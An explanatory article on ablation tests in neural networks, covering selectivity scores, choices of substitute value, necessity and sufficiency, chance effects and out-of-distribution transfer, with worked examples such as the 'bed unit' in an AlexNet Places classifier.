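# Ablating a neuron to test whether a class depends on it, and whether the effect holds on out-of-distribution data

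## What an ablation test measures

In an ablation test, researchers disable one part of a trained neural network and measure which abilities the network loses. The idea comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a small region of an animal's brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. In a network, the damage is exact and reversible because the part is just one or more numbers in a computer's memory. Researchers use the test to check claims about what a part is for, such as "this neuron detects beds".

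A neuron, or unit, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the results and applies a simple function. The number it produces for a given input is its activation. In a convolutional network, a type often used for images, a unit means a channel, which is the map of numbers that one small filter produces as it slides over the image. The class is whatever supposedly depends on the neuron. It can be a category such as "bedroom", a language, a task or a type of behaviour.

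Most claims about neurons start from selectivity, which is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class than to others. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compute it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A neuron that averages 4 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.6.

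A neuron can score high for bedrooms even if the network does not use it to recognise them. Its activation affects the output only through its outgoing weights, which may be close to zero. Later layers may also cancel the signal, or other neurons may carry the same information. To compare neurons' activations with their effect on accuracy, Meyes and his co-authors trained a small network on each of three image collections. They applied the formula first to activations and then to the changes in accuracy after ablation. Neurons that stood out on one measure did not reliably stand out on the other, and the team concluded that neither measure alone is enough to establish a neuron's role.

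Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, draw the same distinction between information a neuron encodes and information the network uses. They audited 300 descriptions, sampled from the best-scoring ones that the language model GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The descriptions were imprecise even about when a neuron was active. The neuron was active on 64% of the words its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the words on which the neuron was active. The team also tested whether the network used the neurons as described. For a supposed "years" neuron, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the one it takes for a different year, and check whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role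 their descriptions suggested.

### The test, step by step

The researcher first states a claim that the test could show to be false, specifying the neuron, the target class, and the measure of performance. For example, "Removing neuron 150 lowers accuracy on bedrooms without changing accuracy on other scenes" is specific enough to test, while "Neuron 150 is about bedrooms" is too vague.

Next, the researcher uses one dataset to choose a neuron, which may be the most selective one or the one that a quick gradient calculation ranks as most influential. The researcher then runs the network on new examples, overwriting the neuron's activation each time. The weights stay the same, but the network computes everything downstream of the neuron from the replacement value.

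An ablation test produces two numbers. M is the intact network, M−N is the network with neuron or group of neurons N ablated, and A(M, T) is the accuracy of M on examples of the target class T. O is the set of all other examples.

target drop = A(M, T) − A(M−N, T)

off-target drop = A(M, O) − A(M−N, O)

If a class depends specifically on a neuron, ablating that neuron should reduce accuracy a lot on that class and only a little on others. A large drop on the target class alone is weak evidence, because an ablation that wrecks the whole network also causes one. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six large language models and 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal, social and physical reasoning). They ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on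 another. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the second task came from the same domain and by 2.5% when it did not.

Accuracy can miss smaller effects because it changes only when the network's top answer changes. Many researchers therefore also track the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the score of either the highest-scoring wrong answer or a chosen wrong answer. The two formulas work equally well with margins.

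The drops must be measured on held-out examples, meaning examples that were not used to choose the neuron. Among thousands of neurons, a few will look important on any sample by chance, and a search for the most important one will find those.

A random control applies the same ablation to equally many randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 sentence pairs to choose the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon and another 500 to test them. In one version of the experiment, ablating the chosen units reduced performance by 7.88% on average, while ablating random units reduced it by 5.82%, nearly three quarters as much. A control can also be too weak if the random neurons happen to be inactive on the test inputs, so it helps to draw many random sets.

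The last step is to repeat the whole measurement with the same neuron on a new kind of data. Choosing a new neuron would no longer test whether the original neuron's role carries over, only whether some neuron plays that role in the new data. The intact network's accuracy on the new data also limits how large the drop can be. If the network classifies only 15% of the new bedroom images correctly, the target drop for bedrooms cannot exceed 15 points.

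### A digit network with twenty hidden units

For example, Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits (*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2019). The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), a first hidden layer of 20 units, a second of 10, and ten outputs. It classified 94.6% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The team then removed the units of the first hidden layer one at a time by setting each unit's incoming weights to zero, which in this network fixes its activation at zero.

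| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Where the damage falls |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mainly digit 1 |
| 12 | 44.5 points | Over 80 points each on 1, 4, 7 and 9; around 30 on 6 and 8; under 10 on the rest |
| 3 | 25.4 points | Several digits, while digit 5 improves by 5.7 points |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Hardly anywhere |

Unit 19 comes close to what people mean by a "digit 1 neuron". Unit 12 shows why the off-target drop must be measured too. If it had been tested only on 4s, the target drop of over 80 points would have seemed to confirm that it detects 4s. But 4s make up only about a tenth of the images, so an overall loss of 44.5 points implies that the other nine digits fell by roughly 40 points on average. Unit 12 seems to respond to some stroke or shape that several digits share.

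Overall accuracy would have ranked the two units in the wrong order for this purpose, because the more specific a neuron is, the less its removal lowers overall accuracy. If a network lost the ability to recognize one digit and nothing else, its accuracy would drop by only about ten percentage points. In a classifier with a thousand equally common categories, losing one category completely would lower accuracy by a tenth of a point.

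The network also had spare capacity. Four of the twenty units, including unit 6, could be removed with little effect. Removing units 12 and 19 together revealed a dependence that single-unit tests had missed. The network then misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone.

This evidence is solid within its limits. The team ablated every unit in the layer, so the other nineteen serve as a control for any one of them, and the effects are far too large to be chance. But the team used the same test images to identify the interesting units and to measure their effects. All the images were also MNIST digits, so the experiment doesn't show whether unit 19 would matter for a 1 on a street sign.

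### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablating a neuron always means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer's computation requires a number from that neuron. The choice of replacement value changes what the test measures.

| Ablation | Substitute value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if this neuron is silent? |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set | What happens if it gives the same typical value for every input? |
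| Resample | Its activation on another input | What happens if it carries the signal of a different input? |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | How well could the rest of the network do without this neuron's information? |

Zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, is the oldest and simplest method. Its weakness, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, is that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. For example, a neuron's activation might usually be 5 and rise to 6 when a bed is in view. Only the increase from 5 to 6 carries information about beds, but zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which later layers have adapted to.

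Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference set, which removes the variation but keeps the constant. If the researcher averages over bedrooms alone, the substitute is 6, a value that signals "bed" on every input, and accuracy on bedrooms will stay high no matter how much the network depends on the neuron. The reference set therefore has to include inputs from outside the class.

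Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the value it takes on another input, and it can test for more specific information when the two inputs are similar. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Zeroing a neuron on this prompt does harm if the neuron carries any relevant information: that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Copying in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the information that differs between the two prompts, which is the landmark. A neuron that carries only information common to both prompts will therefore look irrelevant, so a null result depends on the choice of prompts.

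Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from any substitution into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the neuron carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm that the substitute does by supplying wrong information: a value from a beach photo, inserted into a bedroom, tells later layers that there is no bed. Only deletion measures what the neuron contributed. They therefore search for the constant a* that keeps the ablated network's output closest to the original output on average:

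a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X with the neuron set to a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is a random input from the task, L measures the gap between two outputs, and E is the average over inputs. In practice, a* is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. No substitute that is independent of the input can do less damage than a*, because the damage from a randomly drawn substitute is an average of the damage from each constant it might take, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

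Li and Janson compared ablation methods on whole components of GPT-2 small (attention heads and layers, which are larger than single neurons), using a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. On this task, at least, most of the damage that the standard methods measure is spoofing, which comes from the substitute value. Optimal ablation requires an extra round of fitting, and the constant suits only the inputs on which the researcher fitted it. Like the mean, it needs inputs from outside the class, or the best constant may be the one that signals the right answer.

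*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as pushes along a single axis, with sizes that depend on the data. It measures each push in units of the difference between an input and its partner from the opposite class. Within the range of natural activations, a later component's response changed linearly with the size of the push. In the bed neuron example, mean ablation moves the activation from 6 to a little above 5, while zero ablation moves it at least six times as far.

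Zero and mean ablation insert nearly the same number when a neuron's average activation is close to zero, which helps explain when the choice between them matters. In the grammar experiments of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five language models whose average activations are almost exactly zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Its next-word accuracy fell from 60% to about 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation, but to between 18% and 27% when the replacement activations came from random text.

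For smaller, more specific claims, the conclusion can depend on the ablation method. Zero and resample ablation can even give opposite results for the same few neurons. The choice of method can also affect conclusions about transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, under resample ablation, circuits (sub-networks that researchers extract for one task) did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands, in every model tested. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, and under zero ablation it disappeared. A researcher who used only resample ablation would have reported that the circuits were specialised.

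### Necessary and sufficient

If ablating a neuron lowers performance on the class more than the random control does, the neuron is necessary for that performance in this trained network. The result is little evidence that the task itself requires the neuron, because further training can make up for the loss. Meyes and colleagues (2019) also tested VGG-19, a much larger image classifier. After they disabled a quarter of the filters in one of its two most important layers, one more pass through the training data brought accuracy to within a point of the original.

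A neuron is sufficient if it supports the class when the researcher removes the alternatives, or if copying its activation into a run on another input produces the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Suppose the output needs both A and B. Removing either one breaks it, so each is necessary, but restoring A alone to a run that lacks both doesn't recover the output. If the output instead needs only A or B, either one suffices, but removing just one has no effect, so an ablation test that goes neuron by neuron would miss both.

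Real networks contain circuits of the second kind. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, for small groups of neurons that work together. One group of six promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The team measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after an intervention, a number that is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they part. They used it in three ways:

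- Necessity: remove the group. A high divergence means that the group is necessary.
- Sufficiency: remove every other neuron in the group's layers, except for a few general-purpose ones that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. A low divergence means that the group is sufficient.
- Layer necessity: remove the group and the others together. The divergence must be high, because in layers that contribute nothing to a prediction any group at all would pass as sufficient.

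On thousands of sentences ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. Keeping only those six plus four general-purpose neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. So the group is both necessary and sufficient within its layers.

With the other neurons in those layers already removed, the team tested all 64 combinations of the group's six neurons on 100 prompts. Keeping just one of the six, a neuron in layer 14, reduced the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Removing that neuron while keeping the other five barely changed the divergence, which stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, so the neuron is nearly sufficient but not necessary. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

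*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found that a set of 53 to 92 of the 9,216 neurons in the language model BERT was enough to tell machine-written text from human text. Mean ablation of the set, using means from the training data to avoid leakage from the test examples, lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used all 9,216 neurons by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points. Ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.00 to 0.06 points. Thousands of other neurons carried the same information, so a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing. The evidence is weaker still because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing part during the same run, an effect known as self-repair.

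### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The last step of the test repeats the ablation on out-of-distribution data, which can mean data unlike the model's training data or data unlike the examples used to find the neuron. Pencil sketches are out-of-distribution in the first sense for a classifier trained only on photographs. Hardly any ordinary text is out-of-distribution in that sense for a language model trained on much of the internet, but it may well differ from the examples used to find the neuron. For example, if a researcher found an "addition neuron" using prompts like "2+5=", a word problem about apples would differ from those prompts even though the model saw similar problems in training.

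The difference affects how to interpret a failure. If the target drop disappears on data that are new only to the search, and the intact model handles those data well, then something else in the model is producing the right answers there, and the original claim was too broad. When the data are new to the model itself, its processing may have failed before reaching the neuron, so a missing drop is weaker evidence about the neuron's normal role. Held-out data need not be new in either sense. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on ten million fresh prompts, but drew them from the same mixture of web text, Wikipedia and mathematics as the prompts used in the search. Han and colleagues went further, choosing neurons on one task and testing them on another.

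The second use of "out-of-distribution" refers to activations inside the network. Even when the input is ordinary, an ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If two neurons' joint activations always fall within a circle of radius r, combining the first neuron's value from one input with the second's from another can give a pair as far as 1.41r from the centre, even though each value is natural on its own. Resample ablation of a single neuron mixes values in this way.

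An unnatural combination of activations has no effect on the output if the following weights don't respond to the unnatural direction. It becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and his co-authors construct an example with four neurons, h1 to h4, that feed three more. The outputs of those three add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. One of the three computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. The result is zero or below on all four natural inputs, so this neuron outputs zero for all of them. When the researchers shift an input of class B by the average difference between the classes, the prediction changes to A, and in one of the two cases the change is due entirely to this neuron.

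Zero ablation can be misleading in the same network. The activation h3 equals 1 on every natural input, so it carries no information about the class, and mean ablation of h3 changes nothing. But setting h3 to 0 switches on the silent neuron for both class A inputs. Their scores rise from 0.25 to 1.25 and from 0.5 to 1.5, while the class B scores stay at zero, so the result looks like a strong and selective effect on class A.

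If a researcher computes a neuron's mean on photographs and inserts it while the network processes sketches, the substitute value may be typical for photographs but unusual for sketches. A drop in performance on the sketches could then come from this mismatch rather than from the loss of the neuron's information. Grant and colleagues similarly warn that a substitution that looks harmless in one context can change the output in another, even when the inputs are natural. They recommend measuring how far an intervention pushes activations from their natural range and testing it in several contexts. For a transfer test, that means checking the substitute value on each new kind of data.

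## The bed unit: one neuron in an image classifier

In 2018, two research groups ablated single units in image classifiers to test whether selective units, which respond mainly to one class, matter more to a network than units without a clear preference. Their conclusions seemed to conflict. One group measured the effect over all classes together and found that selective units mattered no more than others. The other measured it for each class separately and found a unit whose removal lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points.

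### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, mainly studied memorisation. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that ablation damaged those networks much faster than networks trained on correct labels. They then studied selective units in three networks trained on correct labels. The smallest had two hidden layers of 128 units and classified MNIST digits. The others were an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

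The team calculated each unit's selectivity, set the unit to zero, and recorded how much the test loss rose. The test loss grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct answers, so it can change even when the network's top answer stays the same.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the ranking of units by selectivity agrees with their ranking by the damage done when they are removed. It is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In the digit network it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing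 others.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing activity. The technical paper warned that methods for explaining a network through its most selective units "may be misleading".

Replacing the unit's output with zero did not inflate the damage. When Morcos and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 networks, mean ablation did more harm than zero ablation, the reverse of what usually happens in language models. This may be because units in these networks output exactly zero whenever their pattern is absent, so the next layer regularly receives zeros. All test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and the team left the effect of a different test distribution to future research.

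### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by repeating this kind of experiment and scoring each class separately. Their main example is AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained on Places, a dataset of photographs in 365 scene classes. They silenced one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy on validation images not used in training.

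Unit 115, in the last convolutional layer, responds to beds. In the images that activate it most, the activation is strongest over a bed. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. When units in the last convolutional layer were removed one at a time, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

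Each class has 200 validation images, so the whole set has 73,000, and every class contributes 1/365 of overall accuracy.

| Unit removed | Class | Fall in class accuracy | Images lost, out of 200 | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Youth hostel | 23 points | 46 | 0.06 points |
| Bed | Bedroom | 15 points | 30 | 0.04 points |
| Waterfall | Waterfall | 50 points | 100 | 0.14 points |

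Ablating the bed unit lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 146 fewer correctly classified images. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 76 of them, which leaves a net loss of 70 images across the other 363 classes, or about 0.1 points per class. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the true figure could be as high as 0.2. The bed unit easily meets the standard of a large target drop and a small off-target drop. Morcos and colleagues could also be right about overall accuracy, because averaging over hundreds of classes hides damage to two of them.

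Averaging explains less in CIFAR-10, where a drop in one class's accuracy is divided by only ten. If ablating a unit there lowered one class's accuracy by 23 points, overall accuracy would fall by 2.3 points, which is easy to see. How the networks were trained may explain part of the difference. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, a procedure that rescales activations during training, and found that it makes units less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, the largest drops in class accuracy became smaller. They also tried dropout, which switches off random units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout in the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the largest class drops for all units in that layer, while the drops in the layer before it grew. The training method therefore partly determines how much a class depends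 on one unit.

### What selectivity predicts

Both groups measured selectivity with the index that Meyes and colleagues later used. The index takes a unit's average activation on its preferred class and its average activation on the other classes, and divides their difference by their sum. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

The more selective an AlexNet unit was by this score, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy and the more it lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. For example, removing a unit could lower accuracy on one class by 50 points but overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Removing a less selective unit could lower accuracy on 100 classes by 2 points each, which would lower overall accuracy by 0.55 points, about four times as much.

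Selectivity is related to the largest class drop, but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the size of the relation at about 0.22 and called it relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant. A high selectivity score is therefore a reason to ablate a unit, but a poor substitute for doing so. Zhou and colleagues found that the summed size of a unit's weights did better in one respect, because it predicted both the overall damage and the largest class drop.

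The index can also overstate how well a unit detects its class. Suppose a unit activates at 10 on one in ten bedroom images and at 0 on the rest, and averages 0.1 on other scenes. Its average on bedrooms is 1, so its selectivity is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.82, although it misses 90% of bedrooms. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found similar problems in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They set a threshold for each unit and counted hits (images of the class above the threshold) and false alarms (other images above it). The units that scored as most selective had few hits, many false alarms, or both. Units earlier researchers had labelled object detectors in two other networks did no better.

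Some of the bed unit's false alarms are harmless, because a unit that responds to beds should be active for hotel rooms as well as bedrooms. Ablation shows that the network needs the unit to classify many bedrooms and hostels correctly, but it cannot show that the unit is active for nearly every bed and hardly anything else, which is what the name "bed detector" suggests.

### Chance and the largest class drop

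The largest class drop is selected from 365 classes, so it can look impressive by chance. Any ablation changes how the network classifies some borderline images, and in some class the new errors will happen to outnumber the corrections.

Suppose that removing a unit has no real effect on any class but randomly changes 2% of images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. A Places class with 200 images then has about four losses and four gains. The net change varies across classes with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04), or 2.8 images, which is 1.4 percentage points. Among 365 classes, the largest drop is usually about three standard deviations, or about 4 points.

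Chance plays a larger role in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 validation images in each. The standard deviation is √(50 × 0.04), or 1.4 images, which is 2.8 points. The worst-hit class would lose about 9 points by chance. Each image counts for 2 points, so that class would usually lose five images, or 10 points.

A researcher who picks the most striking unit in a whole layer chooses from even more unit-class pairs. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, which makes 93,440 pairs for Places and 256,000 for ImageNet.

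| Largest fall expected from chance alone | Places | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One class, chosen in advance (one standard deviation) | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Worst-hit class for one unit | About 4 points | 9 to 10 points |
| Worst-hit class for any of 256 units | About 6 points | About 15 points |

The drops of 15, 23 and 50 points on Places are far above all these levels. They would remain so even if ablation flipped 10% of images each way, when chance alone would produce a drop of about 9 points in the worst-hit class. More than half of the units, when ablated individually, lower accuracy on some class by over 10 points. That finding holds at a flip rate of 2% but would be doubtful at 10%, and researchers can measure the rate by counting the images that change in each direction. On ImageNet, a drop of 8 or 10 points in the worst-hit class is no evidence that a unit has a special role.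 Neither is a drop of 14 points if the unit was picked from a whole layer because of that drop.

Other results from Zhou and colleagues are also evidence against luck as the explanation for the drops. Random flips would produce gains as large as the losses, but the classes that improved after an ablation improved only slightly. The team also ran a control in which they rotated a layer's activations into a new set of directions, each a random mixture of all the units, and set one direction to zero. Searching for the worst-hit class after these ablations involves the same kind of luck, but removing actual units caused larger drops in both AlexNet and ResNet-18.

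Finally, they trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points and tried to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three of the copies, using measures of what each unit responds to. On units from the other two copies, it predicted the worst-hit class correctly 38% to 39% of the time. With 365 classes to choose from, that is too accurate to be luck, even if some classes come up more often than others. But the classifier was still wrong for most units, so a unit's activity doesn't reliably predict which class its removal will hurt most.

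For smaller effects, researchers can name the class before looking at the drops. On Places, a fall of 3 points in a class named in advance is about two standard deviations, but chance alone would produce the same fall in the worst of 365 classes. For the bed unit, obvious candidates are classes such as bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels. Zhou and colleagues instead sorted the classes by damage first, then judged that the worst-hit ones matched what the unit responds to. They also used images from the validation set to show what a unit responds to. These choices hardly matter with a fall of 23 points, but they would with a fall of 5.

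As another safeguard, researchers can use half of the images to find the class with the largest drop and the other half to measure that class's drop. If the first drop was due to luck alone, the second will average zero.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend testing an even more demanding prediction. If a network depends on neurons that detect curves, removing those neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. They also recommend comparing this damage with the damage from removing a direction spread across many neurons, because the network may represent curves mainly in that form. A bed unit could pass the simpler test and fail this one, for example if removing a mixture of twenty units that together represent beds did much more damage than removing unit 115.

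A more recent example shows why damage to several related classes is better evidence than damage to one. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied neuron 39 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The neuron responds mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it lowered accuracy mostly on feline classes. They saw a similar pattern in ViT-B/16, which has a different design. They describe no random control for these ablations, and any one feline class would have to lose more than about 10 points to stand out as the worst of 1,000. However, random damage would be scattered over unrelated classes. ImageNet has 13 feline classes, and if the three worst-hit classes were chosen at random, all three would be feline about twice in a million tries.

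Ji and colleagues also tested their descriptions of neurons by generating pictures of the feature that a neuron supposedly detects. They measured what share of these pictures activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. The average for ResNet-50 was 86%, after they had discarded the worst-performing descriptions. This is good evidence that the neurons' selectivity extends to generated images. It doesn't show whether the network needs those neurons to classify such images, because the team measured the neurons' activity on the pictures, not the effect of ablation.

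### Needed by this network or needed to learn the task

Even a large and well-controlled drop in accuracy shows only that the network Zhou and colleagues trained needs unit 115 to recognise many bedrooms. A network might learn to recognise bedrooms equally well without any such unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation removes a neuron from a network "whose training process assumed the presence of that neuron". The later layers learned their weights while the bed unit was working, so training did not adapt them to its absence. Leavitt and Morcos add that redundancy between units can also make ablation understate a unit's importance.

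To find out whether networks need selective units at all, they trained new networks with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it, and does so more strongly as α becomes more negative. The team applied this to every layer except the output layer, which has to be selective to classify images, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

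In ResNet-18, trained on Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was back to about its original level, and below 0.10 it fell increasingly as selectivity decreased. In ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Increasing selectivity in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy at every setting, down to about 25% at the strongest.

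The penalty could have spread the same selectivity across combinations of units instead of removing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty removed most of the selectivity, but selective combinations remained in the layers close to the output.

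Leavitt and Morcos showed that networks can learn to classify images with much less class selectivity than they normally develop. This is a reason not to conclude that any good classifier must contain a bed unit. Their result concerns selectivity for whole classes, and a unit that responds to a part or object found in many classes can have low class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues showed that in one normally trained network, some classes depend heavily on single units. Someone who wants to predict what a particular classifier will do with bedrooms needs this second result.

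*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* adds a third possibility, that a network needs selective units early in training but much less afterwards. In 2023, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell back over the next few. Penalising selectivity in those layers from the start made the final network clearly less accurate, but starting the penalty after one to five epochs left it almost as accurate as a network trained with no penalty.

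Ablation at different stages of training gave similar results. Removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, though this was less clear in one of the three blocks of layers. At every stage, however, removing random units from those layers did even more damage. In the last block, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues may have found this late-layer effect because they removed units cumulatively, starting with the most selective. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time and found no such effect. The bed unit is in the last convolutional layer, so its importance fits the late-layer effect.

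A direct way to test whether a network can do without a part is to remove it, keep it at zero and resume training. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, did this with individual weights. They call these neurons, but each is a single connection, and a convolutional unit contains many of them. They sorted a network's weights by size into ten equal groups, removed one group and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. Accuracy recovered, sometimes to above its original level, unless they had removed the group with the largest weights. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the lasting damage came from a narrow band within that group, around the top 0.1% of weights.

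The size of the lasting damage is less clear. Chen and colleagues report accuracy 10% to 20% below the original in their abstract, but in their results section they describe a collapse to about 10%, the level of guessing, for two networks on CIFAR-10. They don't estimate how much the results vary between runs. They also acknowledge that removing the largest tenth of a network's weights may leave it with too little capacity, whatever those weights were for. The recoveries are therefore more informative than the failures, because a recovery shows that the remaining weights can take over the lost role, as they did when Meyes and colleagues retrained VGG-19.

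The equivalent experiment for the bed unit would be to hold unit 115 at zero, resume training on Places, and then measure accuracy on new images of bedrooms and youth hostels. If accuracy recovered, the unit would still have been necessary in the original network, but other units could learn to replace it. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran this experiment, though Chen and colleagues list ablating whole units as one of their next steps.

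## The ski-resort units: removing a small group

Zhou and colleagues scored units one at a time, which reveals only the classes that depend heavily on a single unit. Many scenes contain several telltale objects. A network might recognise a ski resort by its snow, mountains or buildings, and still do so when one of these is missing. Three of the four researchers from the bed-unit study also worked on *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which removed units in groups.

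### Ranking and scoring the units

The network was VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained to recognize the same 365 kinds of scene as the bed-unit network. Bau and his co-authors focused on the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. They named each unit by marking the 1% of image positions where it was most active and checking which object a separate program found there. The names are approximate. For the unit they call an airplane detector, the overlap between the marked area and the airplanes was only 9.0% of the area the two covered together.

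To rank the units for a class, the team set each one to zero in turn, without retraining, and recorded how far accuracy on that class fell on the training images. They then removed whole groups of units and measured the drop in accuracy on validation images, 100 per class, which they used neither for training nor for ranking. The four top-ranked units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units that duplicate each other can rank too low with this method, so the top 20 are not necessarily the 20 that would reduce accuracy most if removed together.

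The team used two scores. Accuracy over all scenes is the share of validation images for which the network picks the right answer out of 365, so guessing gives 0.27%. Accuracy on a single class comes from a two-way task, telling ski resorts from everything else, with both sides weighted equally:

two-way accuracy = ½ × [h + (1 − f)] = ½ + ½ × (h − f)

Here h is the share of ski-resort images that the network correctly classifies as ski resorts (hits), and f is the share of other images that it wrongly classifies as ski resorts (false alarms). Guessing makes h and f equal, as does never answering "ski resort", and either way the two-way accuracy is 50%. A two-way accuracy of 53.5% is therefore only slightly better than guessing, while an accuracy of 53.3% over all scenes is about 195 times better than chance.

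### Removing twenty units and keeping only twenty

The third column of this table follows from the formula.

| Units left in the layer | Two-way accuracy, ski resorts | Hits minus false alarms | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 62.8 points | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | 28.0 points | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 7.0 points | 52.6% |
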